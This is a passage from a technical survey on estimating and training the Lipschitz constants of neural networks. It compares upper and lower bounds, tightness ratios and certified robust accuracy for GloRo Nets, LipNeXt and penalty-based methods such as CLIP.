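The global lower bound in the table is the largest quotient from 100 pair searches. The local lower bound is the mean over balls around 100 test images, with radius 1.58 for MNIST and 0.14 for Tiny-ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The last column is the global lower bound divided by the upper bound.

| Test set | Network | Global upper bound | Global lower bound | Mean local lower bound | Tightness ratio |
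|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 54,000 | 140 | 17.1 | 0.3% |
| MNIST | GloRo, ReLU | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 94% |
| MNIST | GloRo, MinMax | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo, MinMax | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 70% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Standard | 22,000,000 | 360 | 40.7 | 0.002% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo, ReLU | 7.7 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 43% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo, MinMax | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 | 47% |

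On CIFAR-10, the mean local lower bound was 96.2 for the standard network and 6.2 for the GloRo Net with ReLU.

For the standard MNIST network, the upper bound is about 390 times the lower bound, and the true constant could be anywhere between them. The lower bound shows that proving a tighter upper bound would help little in certifying this network's predictions. Even if the constant were as low as the lower bound of 140, certifying a prediction at radius 1.58 would require the predicted class's logit to exceed every other logit by more than 221. Many of the predictions are not robust at this radius anyway, since attacks within it reduced the network's accuracy from 99.0 to 45.4 per cent.

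The GloRo Nets' constants are far smaller, but part of that difference may only reflect smaller logits. The tightness ratio, which does not depend on the scale of the logits, rose from well below 1 per cent to between 43 and 94 per cent.

### What a low ratio can mean

A tightness ratio combines the errors of two bounds. If the true constant on CIFAR-10 is 11.0, the value the search found, then the upper bound is 44 per cent too large. If the upper bound is exact, the search reached only 70 per cent of the constant. If the constant is 13.2, both bounds are off by about a sixth.

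The higher the ratio of the lower bound to the upper, the smaller the possible error in either. For the MNIST network with MinMax, the upper bound is at most about 21 per cent too large, and the lower bound at most about 17 per cent too small. The published bounds have only two digits, so the ratio before rounding could be anywhere from 79 to 87 per cent.

For the MinMax networks, the ratio falls as the number of inputs rises from 784 (MNIST) to 3,072 (CIFAR-10) and 12,288 (Tiny-ImageNet). Leino and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that tight bounds are harder to learn in higher dimensions. But they add that the search for lower bounds also gets harder, so some of the apparent looseness may come from lower bounds that are too low.

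Looseness in the upper bounds could explain the whole trend even if no single layer contributed much. The MNIST network has seven layers with weights, and the other two networks have eight. If the lower bounds were exact, an average looseness of about 3 per cent per layer would explain the ratio on MNIST, 4 per cent the ratio on CIFAR-10, and 9 per cent the ratio on Tiny-ImageNet.

Leino and colleagues offer another explanation, which fits their own settings poorly. They write that they ran fewer steps of the power method during training for CIFAR-10 than for MNIST, and fewer still for Tiny-ImageNet, and that more steps might produce tighter bounds. But they list five steps per update for every MinMax network, and these are the networks with ratios of 83, 70 and 47 per cent. The number falls only for the ReLU networks, from ten on MNIST to five on CIFAR-10 and either five or one on Tiny-ImageNet.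 For the reported results, they ran the power method until it converged, so the number of steps during training could affect those results only through the weights the network learned.

For the MinMax networks, the mean local lower bound is an even smaller share of the global upper bound, at 35 per cent on MNIST, 23 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 6 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet. Much of this gap could exist even if both bounds were accurate. On Tiny-ImageNet, the mean local lower bound is only 14 per cent of the global lower bound, perhaps because the network is flatter around most test images than at its steepest point. Local searches that stopped too early would have the same effect.

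Leino and colleagues conclude that a good local upper bound might certify more of a GloRo Net's predictions, though such bounds are hard to compute. They also do not guarantee better results. BCP, an earlier method that uses local bounds for both training and certification, reached a VRA of 51.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.4 per cent for the GloRo Net.

### How much a tighter bound could certify

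Leino and colleagues report that replacing the upper bound with the lower bound would raise the CIFAR-10 network's VRA from 58 to 64 per cent. With a single constant for all pairs of classes, the lead needed to certify an image at radius 36/255 falls from 2.23 under the upper bound of 15.8 to 1.55 under the lower bound of 11.0, so more images pass.

The 64 per cent is a limit on the accuracy that a better proof could verify. It is not itself a verified accuracy, because 11.0 is only a lower bound. A single constant that is valid for every pair of classes must be at least as large as the largest $K_{ij}$, which the search showed is at least 11.0. A larger constant never certifies more images, so no certificate that uses one global constant for all pairs can take this network above 64 per cent, however the constant is computed. This argument assumes that Leino and colleagues used 11.0 for every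 pair, because they do not describe how they made the substitution.

A certificate with a separate constant for each pair of classes can exceed this limit, because the quotient of 11.0 belongs to only one pair, perhaps cat and dog. If the ship–truck constant is 6, for example, a ship image needs a lead of only 0.85 over truck. A pair search can record the largest quotient it finds for each of the 45 pairs, and computing VRA with these lower bounds would give the corresponding limit for such certificates.

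Local constants can also exceed the limit, and so can a global constant that covers only valid images, because the search could leave the pixel range. None of these methods can certify more than 69.2 per cent of the images at this radius, because that is the network's accuracy under attack. For every other image, the network misclassifies the original or changes its prediction within the radius.

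A tighter single constant could close at most about 5.6 percentage points of the gap between 58.4 and 69.2 per cent. It could not certify the images in the remaining 5.2 points, although pair-specific or local constants might certify some of them. Others may not be robust, in which case a stronger attack would lower the 69.2 per cent figure.

These limits apply only to this network's current weights. A network trained with a different bound can do better. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Fazlyab and colleagues trained with pairwise constants reached a VRA of 64.2 per cent.

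A certificate with a high tightness ratio may still miss many robust predictions. The MNIST network with MinMax has a ratio of 83 per cent, but its VRA is 62.8 per cent and its accuracy under attack is 81.9 per cent, a gap of 19 points. Using the exact global constant would reduce the required lead from 3.6 to no lower than 3.0. If the local constant around an image equalled the mean lower bound of 0.8, a lead of 1.3 would be enough. The gap may therefore be due more to the difference between global and local constants than to a loose upper bound, though weak attacks could also account for part of it.

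### Is the lower bound the better guide?

For networks with ordinary training, the bounds are often so far apart that researchers have to decide which one to trust. Khromov and Singh argue for the lower bound, which they compute as the largest Jacobian norm over the training inputs. Their upper bound is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

Their clearest example is a small ReLU classifier with two inputs, each between −5 and 5, and three overlapping classes. After training, the lower bound was 135.8 and the upper bound was 389.1. They then computed the Jacobian norm at a million points across the whole square and found a maximum of 144.2. The lower bound is 0.94 times this maximum, and the upper bound is 2.7 times it. The training points came close to the maximum because the network was steepest near the decision boundary, which ran close to them.

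For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around $10^{27}$ before training. A slope that steep could hardly matter in practice, because if the logits stay within a range of 1,000, it can continue for a distance of at most $10^{-24}$, far less than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1.

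That is a good reason to ignore the upper bound, but it does not show that the true constant is near the lower one. A constant 1,000 times the lower bound would still be 37 orders of magnitude below the upper bound, so knowing that the true constant is closer to the lower bound tells us very little about how close it is.

Khromov and Singh therefore tested whether more inputs would raise the lower bound. For small networks, they added the test set and random blends of training and test inputs, and the largest Jacobian norm stayed much closer to the lower bound than to the upper one. On ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms and computed the norm at a million blends of them. For ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50, the norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two.

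All these reference values come from sampling, so each is itself a lower bound. The values agree, so the extra samples found nothing much steeper, but the blends could miss the same steep regions as the training inputs. Even with the lower bound of 144.2, the constant could be anywhere from 144.2 to 389.1.

A large error is unlikely in the two-input example, because a million points in that square are only about 0.01 apart and would probably not miss a steep region. Covering the 40 inputs of MNIST1D as densely over the same range would take $10^{120}$ points, so the two-input result is weak evidence about image classifiers.

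Their argument is more convincing for what they call the effective Lipschitz constant, which covers only the region where data occur and its surroundings. The GloRo measurements suggest why this restriction matters. In the standard MNIST network, the global search found a slope of 140, about eight times the mean of 17.1 around test images. Comparing a maximum with a mean exaggerates the difference, but a network may well be steeper far from most real inputs.

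Researchers who only want to follow a trend can check whether both bounds show it. For an MNIST1D network with 256 units per hidden layer, training multiplied Khromov and Singh's lower bound by 63 and their upper bound by 66. With 65,536 units, both bounds also rose, but the lower bound was multiplied by 40 and the upper bound by only 10.

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found closer agreement when they varied the width of image classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data. In double descent, test error first falls as networks get larger, then rises until they are just large enough to fit all their training data, and then falls again. The layer product and a measure of steepness at the training images both peaked near the network size at which test error peaked.

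Gamba and colleagues' "empirical Lipschitz constant" is the root mean square of the Jacobian norms, not their maximum. It is still a valid lower bound, though a few very steep inputs barely affect it. The lower and upper bounds peak together, so the true constant plausibly peaks there too, but this isn't proof. If the lower bound goes from 10 to 20 and back while the upper bound goes from 1,000 to 5,000 and back, the true constant could stay at 500 throughout.

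### What layer products prevent ReLU networks from learning

The small gaps in GloRo Nets seem to contradict what Huster, Chiang and Chadha argued in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018), that penalising the layer product restricts what a network can learn.

Huster and colleagues' simplest example is the absolute value, $|x|=\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the network's layer product is 2. They prove that no other choice of weights or layers gives a smaller product, as long as the network uses ReLUs and distance is measured by the largest change in any single coordinate.

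The proof follows the network's output along a straight line through the input space. The sum of the absolute changes in slope along the line, plus the absolute slopes at the two ends, is at most twice the layer product. For $|x|$, the slope changes by 2 at zero and has absolute value 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and the layer product is at least 2.

The tightness ratio is lower for more complicated functions. A zigzag whose slope alternates between 1 and −1, with nine corners, also has Lipschitz constant 1. Its slope changes by 18 in total, and the ends add 2 to make 20, so any ReLU network that computes it has a layer product of at least 10. The tightness ratio for this function therefore cannot exceed 10 per cent.

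The same limit holds for Euclidean distance in networks with one hidden layer. If hidden unit $k$ has input weight $w_k$ and output weight $a_k$, it contributes $2|a_kw_k|$ to the total, and $\sum_k|a_kw_k|$ is at most the layer product, $\|a\|_2\|w\|_2$. Huster and colleagues extend their limit to deeper networks by wrongly assuming that a matrix's Euclidean operator norm never exceeds its $\ell_\infty$ operator norm. A matrix that copies one number into two places has a Euclidean norm of $\sqrt2$ but an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 1.

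They also trained a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST while penalising the layer product. Increasing the penalty allowed larger certificates at first, but eventually it only reduced accuracy. The same happened on the training images, so poor generalisation was not the cause. Adding layers helped only a little.

The distances between classes would allow much larger certified radii. For 95 per cent of MNIST images, the nearest image of a different digit is at least 4.06 away, so in principle a classifier could certify them at a radius of about 2. For CIFAR-10, the corresponding radius is 2.29, about 16 times the 0.14 used for GloRo Nets. Huster and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the function in their proof would probably classify new images poorly.

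The GloRo results are consistent with this limit on ReLU networks. On MNIST, the GloRo Net with ReLU has the tightest bounds in the table, with a ratio of 94 per cent, but the best VRA was 51.9 per cent with ReLU and 62.8 per cent with MinMax. On CIFAR-10, the best VRA was 51.0 per cent with ReLU and 58.4 per cent with MinMax. A ReLU network can get a tight bound by learning a simpler function, which may be a worse classifier.

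MinMax avoids the difficulty with the absolute value. If the first layer maps $x$ to $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, MinMax sorts the two numbers into $(-|x|,|x|)/\sqrt2$, and a last layer with weights $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ turns them into $|x|$. Both layers have norm 1, so the layer product is 1.

### Training that tightens the bound

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, argue that the layer product becomes tight when training penalises it, citing the GloRo measurements as an example. They reason that many different weights give the same function, and a penalty favours those with the smallest layer product.

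Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer divides the first number by 10. Together they change nothing, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Their norms are 10 and 1, however, which makes the layer product 10. Replacing both with layers that do nothing keeps the function the same and reduces the product to 1. Kuang and colleagues prove that for linear layers that together change nothing, minimising the layer product always reaches the true constant. The theorem does not cover networks with activation functions.

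Multiplying the weights into a ReLU by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number does not change the network's output, but it can make the layer product as large as we like. The tightness ratio therefore depends on how the weights represent a function as well as on the function itself.

Kuang and colleagues applied rescaling to an MNIST network with three layers of up to 100 units. The layer-product bound was 26.78. Searching for better scales reduced it to 21.94 in 31 seconds, without changing the function the network computes. ECLipsE, a method based on semidefinite programming, gave 17.88 in almost five minutes. Rescaling alone therefore achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement over the original layer product.

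They also replaced ReLU with an activation that turns each number $v$ into the pair $(\cos v,\sin v)$. The slopes of these two functions are $-\sin v$ and $\cos v$, whose squares always add up to 1. The activation therefore preserves the size of small changes in $v$, whereas a ReLU blocks them when its input is negative.

On MNIST, they trained networks under ten limits on the certified upper bound, from 10 to 100. Their network had the lowest training loss at seven of these limits. At a limit of 100, its loss was 2.5 times lower than Sandwich's, a design based on semidefinite programming. A ReLU network with the same penalty did worse than Sandwich at every limit up to 46.4 and slightly better above that. Test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent for every method.

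These results show that a network can learn well under a limit on its layer product. They do not measure how tight the bound is, because that requires a lower bound on the same network. A lower training loss also does not guarantee a higher VRA. The GloRo Nets' ratios on Tiny-ImageNet are below 50 per cent, so it is unclear whether a penalty is enough to make the layer product tight in larger networks.

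### Networks with a nearly exact bound

Another approach is to build every layer so that it preserves length. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. The network combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of its numbers sideways, up or down. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some numbers and leaves the others alone, so it also preserves the length of small changes.

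In exact arithmetic, the layer-product bound is exact for these blocks. The network then takes the Euclidean norm of each channel's values across the image and passes these norms to a linear last layer. A short calculation shows that the gradient of a margin with respect to the blocks' input has length $\|w_j-w_i\|_2$ wherever it exists, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are rows of the last layer. For this part of the network, the row-difference bound therefore equals the true constant, and the local constants equal the global one. The function in Leino and colleagues' theorem about global constants has the same property.

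Rounding can disturb this equality. LipNeXt trains in low precision and approximates some matrix calculations, although it restores the matrices to orthogonal form after every epoch. Brau and colleagues warn that whether its Lipschitz constant is valid therefore depends on the arithmetic throughout the process, not only in the final certification.

The table gives the highest VRA that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson reported in January 2026 for LipNeXt at radius 36/255. Some of the networks were also trained on images from a generative model.

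| Test set | Generated training images | Accuracy without attack (%) | VRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 57.4 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | No | 45.5 | 35.0 |
| ImageNet | No | 57.0 | 41.2 |

The GloRo Nets of 2021 had reached a VRA of 58.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 22.4 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet at the same radius. VRA still falls quickly as the radius grows. The CIFAR-10 network trained without generated images has a VRA of only 43.3 per cent at three times this radius, and a LipNeXt network trained for radius 1 on ImageNet reached 22.4 per cent.

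Tighter bounds are only one possible reason for the improvement since 2021, because LipNeXt networks are also much larger, with up to two billion weights. In an experiment with 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues kept the depth at 32 blocks and increased the width from 1,024 to 4,096. Verified robust accuracy (VRA) at radius 1 rose from 22.9 to 30.0 per cent, even though the bound on the blocks is equally tight at both widths.

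## Using steep input pairs in training

A pair search can also run during training. The training program keeps a set of input pairs, changes them to increase their difference quotients, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the largest quotient in the set. This penalises an empirical lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, whereas most certified training penalises an upper bound.

### CLIP

Bungert and colleagues named their method CLIP, for "Cheap Lipschitz Training". It has nothing to do with the image–text model of the same name. CLIP minimises the average training loss plus the penalty

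$$\lambda\,\max_{(x,x')\in S}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2},$$

where $S$ is the stored set of pairs, $f$ is the network's whole output vector and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each minibatch, the small group of training images behind one weight update, CLIP does the following:

1. Move both inputs of every stored pair one gradient step towards a larger quotient.
2. Find the largest quotient in the set.
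3. Update the weights to lower the minibatch's loss plus $\lambda$ times that quotient.
4. Raise $\lambda$ slightly if training accuracy is above a chosen target, and lower it otherwise.

The first step multiplies the usual ascent gradient $\nabla q$ by the quotient $q$. Since $q\nabla q$ is the gradient of $q^2/2$, this maximizes half the squared quotient, and the steps are longer for steeper pairs. One step per minibatch can be enough because the pairs keep their positions across weight updates.

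Bungert and colleagues show one pair of Fashion-MNIST images before and after these steps. The network initially classified both images correctly with more than 90 per cent confidence. Afterwards it assigned each image to the other's class with less than 30 per cent confidence, so the pair had moved to the decision boundary.

The word "cheap" refers to a saving in the backward pass. Updating the weights already requires most of the computation for the gradient with respect to the inputs, so the program can reuse those results for the next ascent step. But a penalty on the maximum sends gradients back only through the steepest pair, so the other pairs still need their own backward passes. Bungert and colleagues report no timings.

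### What the penalty does to the fitted function

A small regression problem shows the effect of $\lambda$. Suppose the target is 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$, and the loss is the mean squared error. Any function that fits both points has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1/2. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the exact Lipschitz constant, the best function between the points is a straight line with slope $(1-\lambda)/2$ for $\lambda$ up to 1, so $\lambda=0.2$ gives a slope of 0.4. For $\lambda \ge 1$, the best function is 1/2 everywhere.

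Bungert and colleagues prove the general version. As $\lambda$ grows, the best network's Lipschitz constant never rises and its training loss never falls. If a perfect fit is possible and the weights converge as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, the limit is a perfect fit with the smallest possible constant. These results concern the exact constant, whereas CLIP uses the largest quotient in a stored set, so they do not show that CLIP finds such a network.

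An earlier proof that a best network exists required either a penalty on the size of the weights or restricting the weights to a bounded set. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, removed this condition for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, they found that networks of a fixed size can approach a function that only a larger network can compute. If the training objective is to match that function's values and slopes, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it, and the weights grow without limit.

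### CLIP's experiments

The first experiment fitted a curve to 100 noisy samples from three short intervals between −4 and 4. Without the penalty, the network oscillated strongly in the gaps between the intervals. CLIP's pairs need no target values, so it could draw them from the whole range, and this removed the oscillations. With $\lambda=10$ the curve was too smooth and fitted poorly near the ends.

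For classification, Bungert and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on MNIST and a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST. They set aside 6,000 training images and paired each with a noisy copy. They compared their method with weight decay, which penalises the squared size of the weights, and adjusted the strength of the weight decay towards the same target training accuracy. The attack could move an image by a distance of 2.

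| Data | Training and target accuracy | Test accuracy (%) | With random noise (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 89.8 | 71.8 | 25.3 |
| MNIST | Weight decay, 90% | 89.7 | 71.9 | 24.8 |
| MNIST | CLIP, 90% | 91.6 | 78.0 | 36.2 |
| MNIST | Weight decay, 85% | 87.2 | 72.3 | 24.9 |
| MNIST | CLIP, 85% | 87.2 | 74.5 | 37.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 92.0 | 25.7 | 1.9 |
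| Fashion-MNIST | Weight decay, 90% | 89.6 | 28.1 | 6.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CLIP, 90% | 88.9 | 23.3 | 13.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Weight decay, 85% | 85.4 | 34.2 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | CLIP, 85% | 83.1 | 31.9 | 14.9 |

At these targets, CLIP did better under attack on both datasets but worse with random noise on Fashion-MNIST. With a target of 95 per cent on MNIST, the penalty stayed very weak, and accuracy under attack was 24.4 per cent, no better than with ordinary training.

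The ordinary MNIST network is a weak baseline, since small networks usually classify about 98 per cent of the test images correctly. The attack was also crude, because each step changed the pixels by 0.25, a distance of up to 7 over 784 pixels, before projecting the image back to a distance of 2. A better-tuned attack might lower all the figures in the last column.

Bungert and colleagues report no quotients or gradient norms for the finished networks, so the experiments do not show how far the penalty reduced steepness. Quotients alone would not be enough to judge this, because a network can lower them by shrinking all its outputs. Shrinking the outputs does not change accuracy, so it does not affect CLIP's rule for adjusting $\lambda$, and only the classification loss discourages it.

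### Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization

*Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization* (Terjék, 2019) used an anchored search to train image generators. In a Wasserstein GAN, one network generates images and another, the critic, scores real and generated ones. One measure of the distance between the two sets of images is the largest difference in average score that any critic with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can achieve. The generator learns to reduce this distance, so training must keep the critic's Lipschitz constant near 1.

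The obvious penalty applies to random input pairs whose difference quotient exceeds 1. Earlier researchers had found that this worked on toy problems but gave considerably worse results on CIFAR-10. Terjék hypothesized that random pairs fall far short of the largest violation because each pair gives the slope in only one direction.

Suppose the critic is linear around a CIFAR-10 image and its gradient has norm 10, ten times the limit of 1. The quotient in a random direction then exceeds 1 with a probability of about 3 in 100 million, so a penalty on random pairs near the image would almost always be zero.

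Terjék therefore keeps the image $x$ fixed and searches for a bad direction:

1. Move from $x$ in a random direction, by a distance of 10 in the CIFAR-10 experiment.
2. Compute the gradient of the change in the critic's score at that point and rescale it to length 1.
3. Move from $x$ in this new direction by a random distance between 0.1 and 10.
4. Penalise the square of the amount by which the resulting quotient exceeds 1.

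A single gradient gives the steepest direction exactly when the critic is linear, but may not when it is curved, because the method computes the gradient some distance from $x$. The method also draws the distance at random instead of searching for the one with the largest quotient. Repeating the second step can improve the direction, but each repetition needs another backward pass.

On CIFAR-10, ten training runs with the new method averaged an Inception Score of 8.34 (higher is better) and a Fréchet Inception Distance of 12.96 (lower is better). Both measures use an image classifier to judge generated images. Terjék's own run with a penalty on gradient norms above 1 reached 8.01 and 15.42. On faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the new method did worse than an existing gradient penalty, with a distance of 14.65 against 8.69, perhaps because the program's other settings had been tuned for the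 older penalty.

The critic's gradient norm settled near 5, although the target was 1. This may matter little for training a generator, because multiplying every score by five does not change which images score higher. It would be a serious problem in a classifier, because robustness radii computed from the target of 1 would be at least five times as large as those computed from the true constant.

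### Penalties at training images

In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) skipped the search and penalised the largest gradient norm of the loss among the images in each minibatch. Unlike Bungert and colleagues, they also measured the steepness of the trained networks. For a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10, the penalty alone reduced the largest gradient norm of any output over the test images from 11.67 to 3.12. The error rate fell from 56.0 to 27.1 per cent under attacks of norm 0.1, and from 6.0 to 5.4 per cent on unaltered images.

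Under attacks of norm 1.5, however, the error was 100 per cent with or without the penalty. Adversarial training alone also did better at norm 0.1, with an error of 18.2 per cent. Adding the penalty reduced this only to 16.7 per cent.

Khan and colleagues checked how well their 2026 penalty on random noisy pairs enforced its limit. At the chosen strength, 25 per cent of the sampled pairs still exceeded the limit on MNIST and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10. Making the penalty ten times as strong reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 40 per cent, but also reduced accuracy from 75.5 to 67.0 per cent. The network exceeded the limit even in the random directions the penalty covered.

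They also warn of an error in an early experiment, where they included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to increase. This weakened the attack and made the networks look much more robust than they were. Measuring a network with the same search used to train it carries a similar risk, because training may have removed only the steepness that this search can find. A different search with new starting points is a better test.

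### Penalising a lower or an upper bound

A penalty on pairs can miss a steep region, as the narrow bump from the earlier section shows. If every stored pair lies outside the bump, the ascent steps never reach it, and a penalty on quotients above 1 is zero. An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant includes the bump's large weights wherever the pairs are, so penalizing the bound would shrink those weights.

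The absolute value function illustrates the opposite weakness. Its difference quotients never exceed 1, but a ReLU network with one hidden layer cannot represent it if the layer product is limited to 1. The largest multiple of $|x|$ that such a network can represent is $|x|/2$.

Terjék observed this kind of loss in a small experiment with two-dimensional inputs. The target was 0 on a ring and 1 elsewhere, and the best approximation with Lipschitz constant 1 has slope 1 on both sides of a circle within the ring. Spectral normalisation, which divides each weight matrix by its norm, gave a function whose slope stayed far below 1. Penalties on gradient norms and on adversarial pairs came closer to the best approximation. Terjék compared the methods by plotting gradient norms, gave no error figures and did not intend a ranking. The networks used ReLU activations, and part of the loss might disappear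 with MinMax activations.

The looseness of an upper bound also depends on how training controls it. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) restricts the layers by projecting the weights back to the permitted set during training. *The coupling effect of Lipschitz regularization in deep neural networks* (2019) argues for penalising a bound on the whole network instead, which gives the weights more freedom. For example, with two layers and a total limit of 1, one layer's norm can be 10 if the other's is 0.1. With ReLU or MinMax activations, this freedom adds no new functions, because rescaling the layers can make both norms 1 without changing the output. It could still make training easier or harder.

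A tighter bound takes more computation. In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) penalise the LipSDP bound for networks with one hidden layer. They start from a trained network, then fix its output weights and which hidden units are active for each training example. The remaining problem is convex, so a solver can find its best solution, and the penalised loss is never higher than at the start. CLIP has no such guarantee, but it works with deeper networks.

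Training can control an upper bound with little loss of accuracy. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), simple networks with limited weight norms stayed within one percentage point of the unrestricted network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and fooling them took larger perturbations. GloRo training also produces upper bounds close enough to the Lipschitz constant to certify many predictions. Certifying a network trained with CLIP requires an upper bound computed after training, and CLIP does nothing to keep that bound small. For the deep networks that Finlay and colleagues trained, the layer products were between $10^{12}$ and $10^{23}$.

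Little direct evidence shows which penalty makes a classifier more robust. The weight decay in CLIP's experiments limits the layers only indirectly and does not use a computed Lipschitz bound. Finlay and colleagues compare their error of 78.4 per cent at norm 1.5 with the 89.9 per cent that Qian and Wegman had reported for a method based on upper bounds. But their network also had a layer that limits the size of the logits. The error was 87.8 per cent with that layer alone and 100 per cent with the penalty alone. The two groups also used different attacks. A fair test would train the same architecture with each penalty, tune both equally and run the same attacks.

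Training can also use the two bounds together. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026), which trains networks to imitate chaotic systems, proposes a penalty that keeps a function's Lipschitz constant between two limits. It penalises the layer product when it rises above the upper limit, and the mean Jacobian norm over a minibatch when it falls below the lower one. If both quantities end up within their limits, so does the constant, because it lies between the mean Jacobian norm and the layer product. The lower limit keeps the function from becoming almost flat. The method uses the mean norm rather than the maximum because a single steep point could keep the maximum large while the function was flat nearly everywhere else.
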